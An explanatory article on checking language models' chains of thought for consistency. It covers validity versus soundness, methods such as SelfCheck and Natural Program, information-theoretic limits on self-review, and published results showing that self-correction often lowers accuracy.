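# Chain-of-thought verification: checking a model's stated reasoning for consistency before it answers

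## What checking a chain of thought means

Chain-of-thought verification means checking the reasoning a language model writes out before anyone relies on its answer. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Many questions take several steps to answer, and these programs often get one of the steps wrong. If the steps are written out, a person, another program or the same model on a second pass can check them for mistakes. Checking may not improve the answer, however, because reasoning can be consistent and still start from a false premise.

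The written steps are called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write them by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. A few months later, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step", which also raised scores on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles.

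The order matters. In one variation Wei and colleagues had the model write its reasoning after the answer, and it then did about as well as with no reasoning at all. A review has to come before the final answer too, since later text cannot change what the model has already written. A prompt that asks for one might read:

> Work through this question in numbered steps. Then check the steps, which may be right or wrong, for arithmetic errors, contradictions with each other or with the question, and conclusions that don't follow. Correct any errors you find before writing your final answer on its own line.

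The neutral "right or wrong" follows a review prompt in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper splits the job into separate requests. The model answers, then reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers the original question again with the feedback in view. This is self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. The verifier is whatever does the reviewing, which may be the model that wrote the chain, a different model or an ordinary program.

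A consistency check tests whether the steps of a chain agree with each other, with the question or source text, and with the answer. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no commonly agreed definition of "consistency", and many of the studies they reviewed measure something else, such as whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question.

### One question, three chains

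Suppose a model is asked whether Ada, who was born in 2003, could have voted in 2019 in a country where the voting age is 18. She turned 16 that year, so she could not. If the question leaves out her birth year, it becomes a closed-book question, meaning the model must recall the year without search or documents. The model could then go wrong in several ways.

| | Birth year recalled | Age worked out for 2019 | Answer | Valid? | Premises true? | Answer correct? |
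|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 2003 | 18 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chain B | 2000 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chain C | 2005 | 14 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In Chain A, the model uses the right year but makes a subtraction error. In Chain B, the year is wrong and the subtraction is correct. In Chain C, the year is wrong in the other direction, and the model gets the right answer by luck.

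A premise is a statement that a step relies on, taken from the question, a document or the model's memory. The birth years in Chains B and C are false premises and also hallucinations, the usual name for false statements presented as fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument, roughly, as one whose form rules out a false conclusion if the premises are true. Its example is that all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid even though its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is always true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, but doesn't guarantee one.

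Chain B has the same problem as the toaster argument, but its numbers are plausible. Rereading it will only confirm that 2019 − 2000 is 19 and that 19 is over 18. A check that tests only whether the steps agree will reject Chain A and pass the other two, even though one of them has the wrong answer. Factual accuracy, the share of answers or claims that are true, therefore needs to be measured separately.

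Real models produce many chains like B. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) studies questions that assume some claim is true. It includes a manual analysis of 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false assumption. Both are reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. In 82% of the 240 responses, the model made small errors while gathering evidence, built on them, and reached a coherent, confident and wrong conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a reasoning model can often backtrack from a bad step in mathematics or logic, but a wrong fact gives it less of a signal that it has made a mistake.

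Correct answers with errors in the working are also easy to find, especially on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first wrong step in mathematical solutions from a dozen open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set. Wei and colleagues had found a similar rate on easy problems, where 2 of 50 correct answers were coincidences.

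Newer models also give right answers with false steps in their reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 83 were wrong, 130 were right with clean reasoning, and 24 were right but contained a false step, about 16% of the right answers. They counted a false claim as an error even if the model made it while trying an approach it later dropped, so a false step doesn't necessarily mean the model got lucky.

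### What a check can compare

The most familiar kind of check compares a step with the steps before it. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) does this in four stages, each a separate request to the model. For the subtraction in Chain A, the model would first state the step's purpose (finding Ada's age in 2019) and then pick out the information it depends on (2003 and 2019). Next it would redo the step using only that information, not the original step, and finally compare the two results. The new result would be 16 and the original is 18, so the step would fail.

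The method assumes that everything a step uses is correct. In Chain B, the model would redo 2019 − 2000, get 19 again and accept the step. It could try to recall the birth year again, but it would be relying on the same memory that produced 2000. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers separate questions about its own claims, which helps only if the second recall is better than the first.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate check for each type of fault. One verifier judges whether a step is relevant to the question, and another judges whether it contradicts an earlier step. For arithmetic, a model extracts the formula and a program calculates it, which would catch the error in Chain A without any judgement. Other researchers translate whole arguments into formal logic and use a solver, a program that mechanically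 checks whether the conclusion follows.

A step that comes after an error can still follow from the line before it. Chain A's last line, that an 18-year-old can vote, is an example. Zheng and colleagues considered it debatable whether such steps are mistakes, so their annotators marked only the earliest error in each solution.

A check can also compare a step with the question or a source text. If the question came with Ada's biography, Chains B and C would both fail at the first line. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call this kind of agreement groundedness and distinguish it from validity with a similar example, in which a step says Einstein died in 1965 instead of 1955. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the correct year, and invalid if earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. The false sentence in Chain B passes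 both tests because the correct information appears in neither the question nor an earlier step.

The type of fault depends heavily on the task. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) gave models passages to reason from and had an AI judge flag faulty steps. At least 98% of the errors on exam-style logic questions were bad inferences, while at least 97% of those on questions that require combining facts from several passages involved mishandled evidence. In a smaller set that people labelled, 49.5% of the chains with an unsupported step still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose that set from chains on which AI judges had disagreed, so the figure describes difficult cases and is probably a poor guide to ordinary ones.

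Another approach tests the final answer, rather than the steps, against the conditions in the question. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) does this by working backwards. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples and Adam has 8, and the model is asked how many more Jackie has. It produces two candidate answers, 18 and 2. The method turns each into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 more apples than Adam", hides one of the original numbers and asks the model to recover it. If Jackie's 10 is hidden, the answer 2 correctly gives 10, but 18 gives 26. Where there are no numbers to hide, the model judges whether the conditions and the answer can all be true together. Chain B would pass either check, because the question mentions only the year 2019 and a voting age of 18, and "yes" is compatible with both.

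A check can also compare the answer with the chain that is supposed to support it, because a model can work out that Ada was 16 and still answer "yes". In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) require the steps of a valid trace to be correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

They treat faithfulness as a separate property. A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model settles on "no" because of the question's wording and then writes a valid subtraction to support it, the chain is valid but not faithful. They suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that authors more commonly use "faithful" to mean agreement with the source or with earlier steps. "Grounded" and "valid" already cover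 those meanings, so keeping "faithful" for the link between the chain and the model is less confusing.

Finally, a check can compare one chain with another. In self-consistency, the model writes several chains for the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the most common answer is chosen without inspecting individual steps. If the model happened to produce Chains A, B and C, the method would choose "yes" by two votes to one, which is the wrong answer. The term "self-consistency" is also used in different ways. Novikova and colleagues record other authors using it for stable explanations across similar questions, or for agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer.

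### What to do with the result

With the prompt at the start, the model uses the check to revise its answer. If the check shows that 18 should have been 16, the model changes its "yes" to "no". It can also change a correct answer to a wrong one, and Huang and colleagues regard preventing this as the key to making self-correction work.

A second use is to choose among candidates. Weng and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest verification score. SelfCheck gives each chain a weight and holds a weighted vote:

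w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u))

Here c is the number of steps that the redone version contradicts, and u is the number for which the comparison is inconclusive. A chain with no failed steps gets a weight of 1, and a single contradiction lowers it to about 0.54. Suppose the subtraction in Chain A fails and everything else passes. "Yes" then gets 0.54 from Chain A and 1 from Chain B, while "no" gets 1 from Chain C. The wrong answer, "yes", still wins, even though the check correctly lowered Chain A's weight for its bad arithmetic.

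The last option is to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Miao and colleagues found that filtering out solutions with low confidence scores cut the proportion of incorrect ones by 9%, 22.8% and 16.2% on three sets of mathematics problems. A cut-off of 0.8, for example, would remove Chain A and keep Chain B, which has full marks. Abstention requires less of a verifier than revision does. The model must find a better answer to revise one, but it can decide which answers to trust using only scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A verifier could plausibly be good enough for abstention but useless for revision.

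In 2022 and 2023, much of this work consisted of writing better prompts without retraining the models. Researchers have since begun training models to check themselves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. Their model solves mathematics problems and is rewarded for correctly judging whether its own solutions are right. They chose this approach because training a model to solve problems did not bring a matching improvement in its ability to check solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar gap in advanced reasoning models, and a training schedule that switches to self-checking when progress on solving problems stalls.

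## What rereading can and cannot add, in theory

When a model reviews its own chain of thought, the only new material it has is text it wrote itself. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation on a question after training. The theorem covers review prompts, longer chains of thought and votes among several chains.

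### The limit for a fixed model

The theorem covers any procedure that starts from a question and queries a model. The procedure can use each response to choose the next query, for any number of rounds, and it can read the probabilities the model assigns to its words. It then works out a final answer from the transcript, the record of all queries and responses. It can't search the web or consult a document, and the model doesn't change during the procedure.

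The true answer can then influence the final answer by only one route:

truth → model → transcript → final answer

The truth shaped the model through its training data, the model produced the responses, and the final answer comes from the transcript. The proof goes round by round. In each round, the procedure picks a query based on what it has already seen, and the response depends only on the model and that query. So the truth has no further effect on the transcript after training.

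Information theory has a standard result for chains like this, the data-processing inequality. Write A for the true answer, M for the model, T for the transcript and R for the final answer. For a given question:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I(A; R) is the mutual information between the true answer and the final answer, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely candidates. The final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model does, no matter how many rounds of review there are.

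Even when a question has one fixed answer, the theorem treats the truth as a random draw before training and the model as a random result of training. The information is therefore an average over many possible answers and models, and nobody can calculate it from a single response.

Retraining a model on its own outputs is subject to the same limit. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to such loops and finds that no round can have more information than the one before it. External data or a check against the true answers can add information.

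### From bits to an error rate

Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, converts limited information into a minimum error rate. If a question has m equally likely candidate answers and information is in bits, then:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate answers and the model has 1 bit of information about which is correct. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, the error rate is at least 1 − 2/9.97, or about 80%, no matter how many times the model rereads its reasoning.

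The real error rate would be higher, by an amount that depends on the form the information takes. If the bit identifies which half of the list contains the answer, the model must still guess among 500 candidates and will be wrong 99.8% of the time. A model that has memorised one answer in ten and has no information about the rest also has about 1 bit per question on average, but its error rate is about 90%. Even the most favourable arrangement gives an error rate above 83%. The formula gives a lower figure because it rounds one term up to a full bit for simplicity.

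The bound is looser still when the model has no information. With 1,000 candidate answers, it gives a minimum error rate of about 90%, although a blind guess would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With two candidates, the minimum is zero, so the bound doesn't limit accuracy on yes-or-no questions like whether Ada could have voted.

The formula relies on an assumption that Zhao and colleagues call "arbitrary facts". It says that each question has a finite list of equally likely candidate answers, and that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. A stranger's birthday nearly fits this description. Because the answers are independent, a model can't infer a fact from other facts it has learned, so if the fact is missing from its training data, I(A; M) is zero. The data-processing inequality holds without this assumption.

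Most real facts are less arbitrary than this. A first name gives some hint of when a person was born, for example. For candidates that aren't equally likely, Zhao and colleagues give a more general version:

error rate ≥ (H − I(A; M) − 1) / log₂ m

H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone consults the model. If one candidate is much more likely than the others, H is small, and a model can do well by always guessing that one.

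### Information the model has but hasn't used

The answer to 2019 − 2003 follows from the question, so H is zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero, but Chain A still got it wrong. Zhao and colleagues would call this a compute-limited question, meaning that the model has enough information to answer but has failed to extract or use it, and more computation can help. On an information-limited question, the model has too little information about the answer, and computation alone can't supply what is missing.

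Checking can therefore correct answers reliably only when the question is compute-limited. A second attempt at 2019 − 2003 can succeed because the question contains all the information needed. But if the model has no information about which of 1,000 equally likely towns Ada was born in, and its first guess is wrong, a different guess has only a 1 in 999 chance of being right.

The model could still abstain, which would avoid a false answer but would not make it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues show that the share of all questions answered falsely is at least the share the model attempts minus (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m. In the example with 1,000 candidates and 1 bit, the subtracted term is about 20 percentage points. If the model attempts every question, it answers at least 80% of them falsely. If it attempts half, it answers at least 30% of all questions falsely. Extra reasoning that only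 makes the model more willing to answer will produce more hallucinations.

Many questions have both a compute-limited and an information-limited part. In Ada's closed-book question, a review can fix the subtraction, but it can fix the year only if the correct year is stored in the model's weights.

The theorem's ceiling ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with an intercepted encrypted message. In the standard theory, the message can contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but most people would learn nothing from it until it was decrypted. Xu and colleagues define a measure that counts only the information a limited class of predictors can use, and by this measure computation can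 create information. The data-processing inequality still holds in the standard theory, because decrypting the message makes its contents accessible without adding to them.

Questions about remembered facts can be compute-limited too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. This is roughly what we would expect if extra computation mostly helps a model recall what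 it has already stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model then answered 26.2% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, up from 20.6% with no reasoning. The filler contains no facts, so the model must already have had the information behind the extra correct answers. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) made recall worse.

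A user usually can't tell which kind of question they have asked. Retrieval avoids this problem because a search result or document is a second source of information about the truth, which raises the highest accuracy the model can reach. Without retrieval, extra thinking did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

### When revision pays

The theorem limits how much a review can improve accuracy, but a review can also make it worse. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the review, h the share of wrong answers it fixes, and f the share of right answers it spoils. The answers that are right afterwards are the ones that were right and survived, p(1 − f), plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − p)h:

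new accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Revision pays when the gains, (1 − p)h, are larger than the losses, pf. Rearranging gives p < h / (h + f), so the same verifier can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Take a verifier that fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils only 5% of right ones. Its break-even point is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. With 2,000 questions, the results would be:

| Starting accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | New accuracy |
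|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 50 | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 91.25% |

When 95% of the model's initial answers are right, the verifier is still four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. But it spoils more answers than it fixes, because there are 19 times as many right answers as wrong ones.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula and reports the counts behind it. Llama-3.1-70B first answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35.0%) but made 159 of the right ones wrong (5.4%), so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At these rates, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 87%, and the model started at 89%. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers but made 19.1% of its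 right ones wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17.4% of its answers were right to begin with.

A gain like this may not come entirely from better reasoning. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) point out that a marking program may fail to read a model's first answer but succeed with its second. They found that across 12 combinations of model and task in which unreadable answers were common, changes in readability generally affected the score more than changes between readable answers. Zhang also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the 8B model's improvement could come from answers becoming readable.

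Chen, Qu and Wang also split h and f into two steps each. To fix a wrong answer, the model has to flag it and then find the right one. It spoils a right answer when it flags it by mistake and then changes it to a wrong one. The verifier in the table might flag 40% of wrong answers and repair half of them, which gives h = 0.2, and flag 5% of right answers and spoil them all, which gives f = 0.05. It would then flag wrong answers at 8 times the rate of right ones, but it would need to flag them at 38 times the rate to break even at a starting accuracy of 95%.

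If the review runs repeatedly, accuracy converges on the break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* by applying the formula repeatedly with h and f held constant. With the verifier in the table, each round closes a quarter of the gap to the break-even point of 80%. A model that starts at 95% falls to 91.25%, then to about 88.4%, and one that starts at 50% climbs towards 80%. The curves that Yang and colleagues predicted closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds of self-correction.

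A verifier's rates may differ between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. If so, h falls as p rises, and the break-even point falls too unless the stronger model also spoils fewer right answers.

The verifier in the table can still help a model decide when to abstain. Suppose the model with 95% accuracy declines to answer whenever the verifier flags a problem. Out of 2,000 questions, it withholds 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Of the 1,865 answers it gives, 60 are wrong, or 3.2%, compared with 8.75% if it had revised instead. Whether this is worth losing 95 right answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

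Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, identify two properties that make a verifier's scores useful for deciding which answers to trust. A verifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are right. It is sharp if its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a verifier that scored every answer at 0.95 would be calibrated but wouldn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. When the scores are calibrated, the best policy is to accept answers above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and send the rest to a more expensive check, such as a person.

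### Contradictions as evidence of error

There is good reason to expect consistency checks to improve accuracy. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, so looking for contradictions is a way to detect errors without knowing the truth. If a model makes statements in pairs and 30% of the pairs are contradictory, at least 15% of its statements must be false.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds in *Position* that developers should train models to give answers that agree with each other. In one of their examples, a model that learns "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The example also shows a weakness of the approach. Japan has had several emperors since Meiji, so a model could give answers that agree with each other and still treat a false statement as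 fact.

Removing a contradiction raises accuracy only if the model keeps the true statement. Suppose a model accepts both "Ada was born in 2003" and "Ada was not born in 2003", so one of its two judgements is right. To become consistent, it must keep one statement and reject the other. Both judgements will then be right if it keeps the true statement, and wrong if it keeps the false one. A model that keeps the statement it is more confident in will therefore gain accuracy when that statement is true and lose accuracy when it is false.

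With 100 such pairs, the model starts with 100 right judgements out of 200. If it is more confident in the true statement in 70 of the pairs, it ends up with 140 right. If it is more confident in the true statement in only 30, it ends up with 60. All the contradictions are gone in both cases, so a consistency score would improve by the same amount whether accuracy rose or fell by 20 percentage points.

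This fits the data-processing inequality, because the gain comes from confidence that was already in the model. If the model were equally likely to favour either statement, removing the contradictions would leave accuracy at 50% on average. A model that favours the false statement in 70 pairs also holds information in the technical sense, since anyone who knew of this tendency could reverse its choices. Discovering the tendency would require outside evidence of which statements are true.

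Some conflicting statements can both be false. "Ada was born in 2000" and "Ada was born in 2005" conflict, but if she was born in neither year, dropping one statement still leaves a wrong one.

Comparing more statements can help identify a false one, even when the model is more confident in it than in any of the others. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 that Ada was born in 2000, 0.65 that she turned 16 in 2019, and 0.65 that she turned 18 in 2021. The last two are true and agree with each other, but both conflict with the first. A method that resolves the conflict by giving up as little total confidence as possible will drop the birth year (0.7) and keep the two true statements (1.3 together). Some researchers do this with whole networks of statements, called belief graphs.

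Checking for consistency works only if the model's errors are at least partly independent. If the model works out the other two statements from a false birth year, all three will agree, as the steps of Chain B do. Pres and colleagues combine training for agreement with ordinary training on correct answers or external rewards, because a model trained for agreement alone could achieve it in trivial ways.

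## Review prompts on problems that can be worked out

Checking is most likely to work on arithmetic, logic puzzles and mathematical proofs, because the question contains all the information the model needs. Even on these problems, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether review prompts help. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing two different kinds of experiment: those in which the model writes several answers and a check is used to choose among them, and those in which it writes a single answer and then revises it.

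### Early methods for choosing among answers

Weng and colleagues' backward check hides a number in the question and tests whether the model can recover it from a candidate answer. In their main experiment, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, wrote five chains of thought for each question. The researchers hid the question's numbers one at a time, had the model try to recover each from a candidate answer, and repeated this ten times per candidate. The candidate with the most successful recoveries became the final answer.

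On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that most later studies also use, accuracy rose from 60.8% with a single chain to 65.1% with the check. On five other arithmetic sets, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.6 points. The gains were 0.4 points on commonsense questions and 1.1 on date questions, where the model could only judge whether the conditions and the answer were consistent.

This comparison favors the method, which generated five chains to the baseline's one. Weng and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison by adding the check to self-consistency voting. Self-consistency alone scored 78.0% on GSM8K, far above the 65.1% from the check alone. Adding the check raised the score to 78.3%, and the gain was below half a percentage point on all eight datasets.

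The check did help somewhat in picking out right answers. Weng and colleagues looked at the GSM8K questions for which the model had written one right answer and at least one wrong one. Picking at random would have been right 35.7% of the time, and picking with the check was right 58.9% of the time. But the model's single most likely chain was right on 53.4% of those questions, so using the check was only slightly better than taking that chain's answer.

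Some numbers can't be recovered from any answer. In one of the paper's examples, Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday at $13 an hour, and the question asks for the weekend's earnings. The right answer, $169, covers only Saturday and Sunday, so Friday's hours can't be worked out from it. Hiding each number in turn reduces this problem, because the numbers that can be recovered still count towards the score.

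SelfCheck, which Miao and colleagues published in 2023, has the model redo each step from its stated inputs and compares the result with the original. They prefer this to having the model judge each step directly because training text contains far more solving than checking, and because a model that judges its own step is likely to repeat any error it made when writing it.

In their worked example, the task is to find the area enclosed by a curve. The solution correctly reached the equation x² + y² = 6x, but then completed the square wrongly and got a circle of radius 3/2. In a separate request, the model completed the square given only that equation and got a radius of 3. The two results disagreed, so the step failed the check. The correct area is 9π, four times the original answer.

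Miao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, on MathQA (multiple-choice problems at middle-school level) and on MATH (competition problems). In one experiment GPT-3.5 wrote two solutions to each question and then checked them. When only one of the two is right, a majority vote is a coin toss, so the check's contribution is easy to isolate:

| | Both solutions right | Only one right | Accuracy with a coin toss | Accuracy with SelfCheck | Right solution chosen when only one was right |
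|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.2% | 23.0% | 71.7% | 74.3% | 61% |
| MathQA | 46.0% | 26.4% | 59.2% | 64.6% | 70% |
| MATH | 24.2% | 23.2% | 35.8% | 38.0% | 59% |

The last column follows from the others. On GSM8K, for example, SelfCheck got 74.3 − 60.2 = 14.1 points out of a possible 23.0, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

GPT-4 scored 87.1% on GSM8K without checking and 86.9% when it checked itself, but 88.1% when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the checking. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because two different models make less similar mistakes. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy was higher with GPT-4 as the checker (51.3%) than with GPT-3.5 (48.9%).

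The study also tested simpler prompts on 100 MathQA questions. A score of 50% means the checker can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Asking GPT-3.5 to check a whole solution at once scored 55.0%, and asking about each step in a single request scored 57.2%. Picking out the relevant inputs and then asking for errors scored 63.1%, and redoing the step scored 66.7%. With so few questions, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

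Natural Program is a format for writing chains of thought that makes them easier to check. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had the model number the facts in the question and then cite, at each step, the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it relied on. A chain about rainfall might look like this:

1. March had 0.81 inches of rain.
2. April had 0.35 inches less than March.
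3. The question asks for April's rainfall.
4. (from 2) April had 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches.

To check line 4, the method sends the model a new request containing only that line and the premises it cites. The model answers "yes" or "no" three times, and the majority decides. Line 4 should fail, because it uses March's figure without citing line 1. A chain passes only if every step passes. The method generates ten chains, discards those that fail and takes the most common answer among the rest. If none passes, the method can return "unknown".

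Ling and colleagues tested the check on chains that people had labelled, using 50 valid and 50 faulty ones from each of six sets of problems. When GPT-3.5 judged whole chains, it passed 97% of the valid ones but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. With Natural Program, it passed 85% of the valid chains and caught 54% of the faulty ones. Its detection rate for faulty chains varied widely between tasks, from 84% on GSM8K to only 6% on joining the last letters of words, where each step depends on all the previous ones.

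The method classified 69% of chains correctly when the prompt included only the cited premises and a worked example of a check. Accuracy fell to 57% when the prompt included every premise, and to 53% without the worked example.

Writing in the new format matched or improved accuracy on many of the tasks, but discarding the chains that failed the improved check then lowered it slightly. On the last-letters task, the format raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.0%, and the filter lowered it to 92.6%. Ling and colleagues attribute much of the loss to discarding chains like the rainfall one, which reach the right answer despite a fault in the reasoning.

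Another example shows why a chain that reaches the right answer might still deserve rejection. A problem asks how much more likely a die is to land above 3 than to land on even numbers twice in a row. The correct probabilities are 50% and 25%. GPT-3.5 calculated 1/3 and 1/12, but the difference between these wrong values is also 25 percentage points, so its final answer was right. Rejecting this chain would remove unsound reasoning, but it would count against the filter in an accuracy score.

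The filter also missed misreadings. When a question asked how many pennies Melanie had, GPT-3.5 converted her quarters into pennies and added them in, and the later steps followed from that mistake. This resembles Chain B in the Ada example, except that the false premise came from misreading the question and not from memory.

### Why choosing and revising need separate scores

None of these methods writes a new answer after finding a fault. Vacareanu and colleagues avoided revision because it had failed in their preliminary tests. They had Falcon-40B, an open model, write 40 chains per problem and kept the one with the best scores for relevance, arithmetic, consistency and how predictable the text was to the model. On GSM8K, this gave 45.9% accuracy, compared with 29.2% for a random chain. Choosing by predictability alone gave 40.5%, so the other three scores contributed only part of the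 gain. On three of the nine sets, predictability alone did better than all four scores combined.

Choosing between answers requires less accuracy from a verifier than revising one. If a model has written two answers and exactly one is right, a verifier that picks the right one more than half the time does better than chance, however accurate the model was initially. Revision improves accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below the break-even point.

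A method that chooses among candidates can't produce an answer that none of them contains. In the SelfCheck experiment, at least one of the two GSM8K solutions was right for 83.2% of questions, so even a perfect verifier could not have exceeded that accuracy. The fair baseline for choosing among ten answers is a simple vote among them, while a method that revises one answer should at least beat leaving it unchanged.

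### Revising a single answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues measured accuracy before a review and after each of two rounds. These are the results on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations:

| Model | GSM8K: before | Round 1 | Round 2 | CommonsenseQA: before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
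| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model ended up less accurate than it started. The GPT-3.5 results cover the full test sets, but the others come from samples of 200 questions, so one question changes accuracy by half a percentage point. The small losses for GPT-4-Turbo could therefore be noise, but the Llama-2 losses are clearly too large for that.

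On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. In CommonsenseQA, the wrong options are often loosely relevant, and a request for a review may push the model towards one of them. This is a plausible explanation for the large drop on that benchmark.

The wording of the review prompt also affected the results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received a prompt that told them to find problems with their answer, which presupposes that there are some. In one case GPT-3.5 had correctly worked out that a month of yogurt would cost $75, but its review began by saying it had made a mistake. A leading prompt can't explain all the results, though, because the Llama-2 results in the table come from a neutral prompt. Huang and colleagues tried two more prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2,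 and neither produced a gain. The gentlest prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

Reviews sometimes worked as intended. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, a figure that already allows for a quarter of them not coming. GPT-3.5 initially subtracted the absent quarter a second time and answered 9 bags. In its review, it corrected the double counting and changed the answer to 12. But successes like this were rarer than the mistakes that reviews introduced.

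Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on the same problems. RCI and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The loop ended once the model's answer was right, so the rate of spoiled answers in the break-even formula was zero and any repair counted as a gain. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect with GPT-3.5, which rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA when the correct answers were used as a stopping signal.

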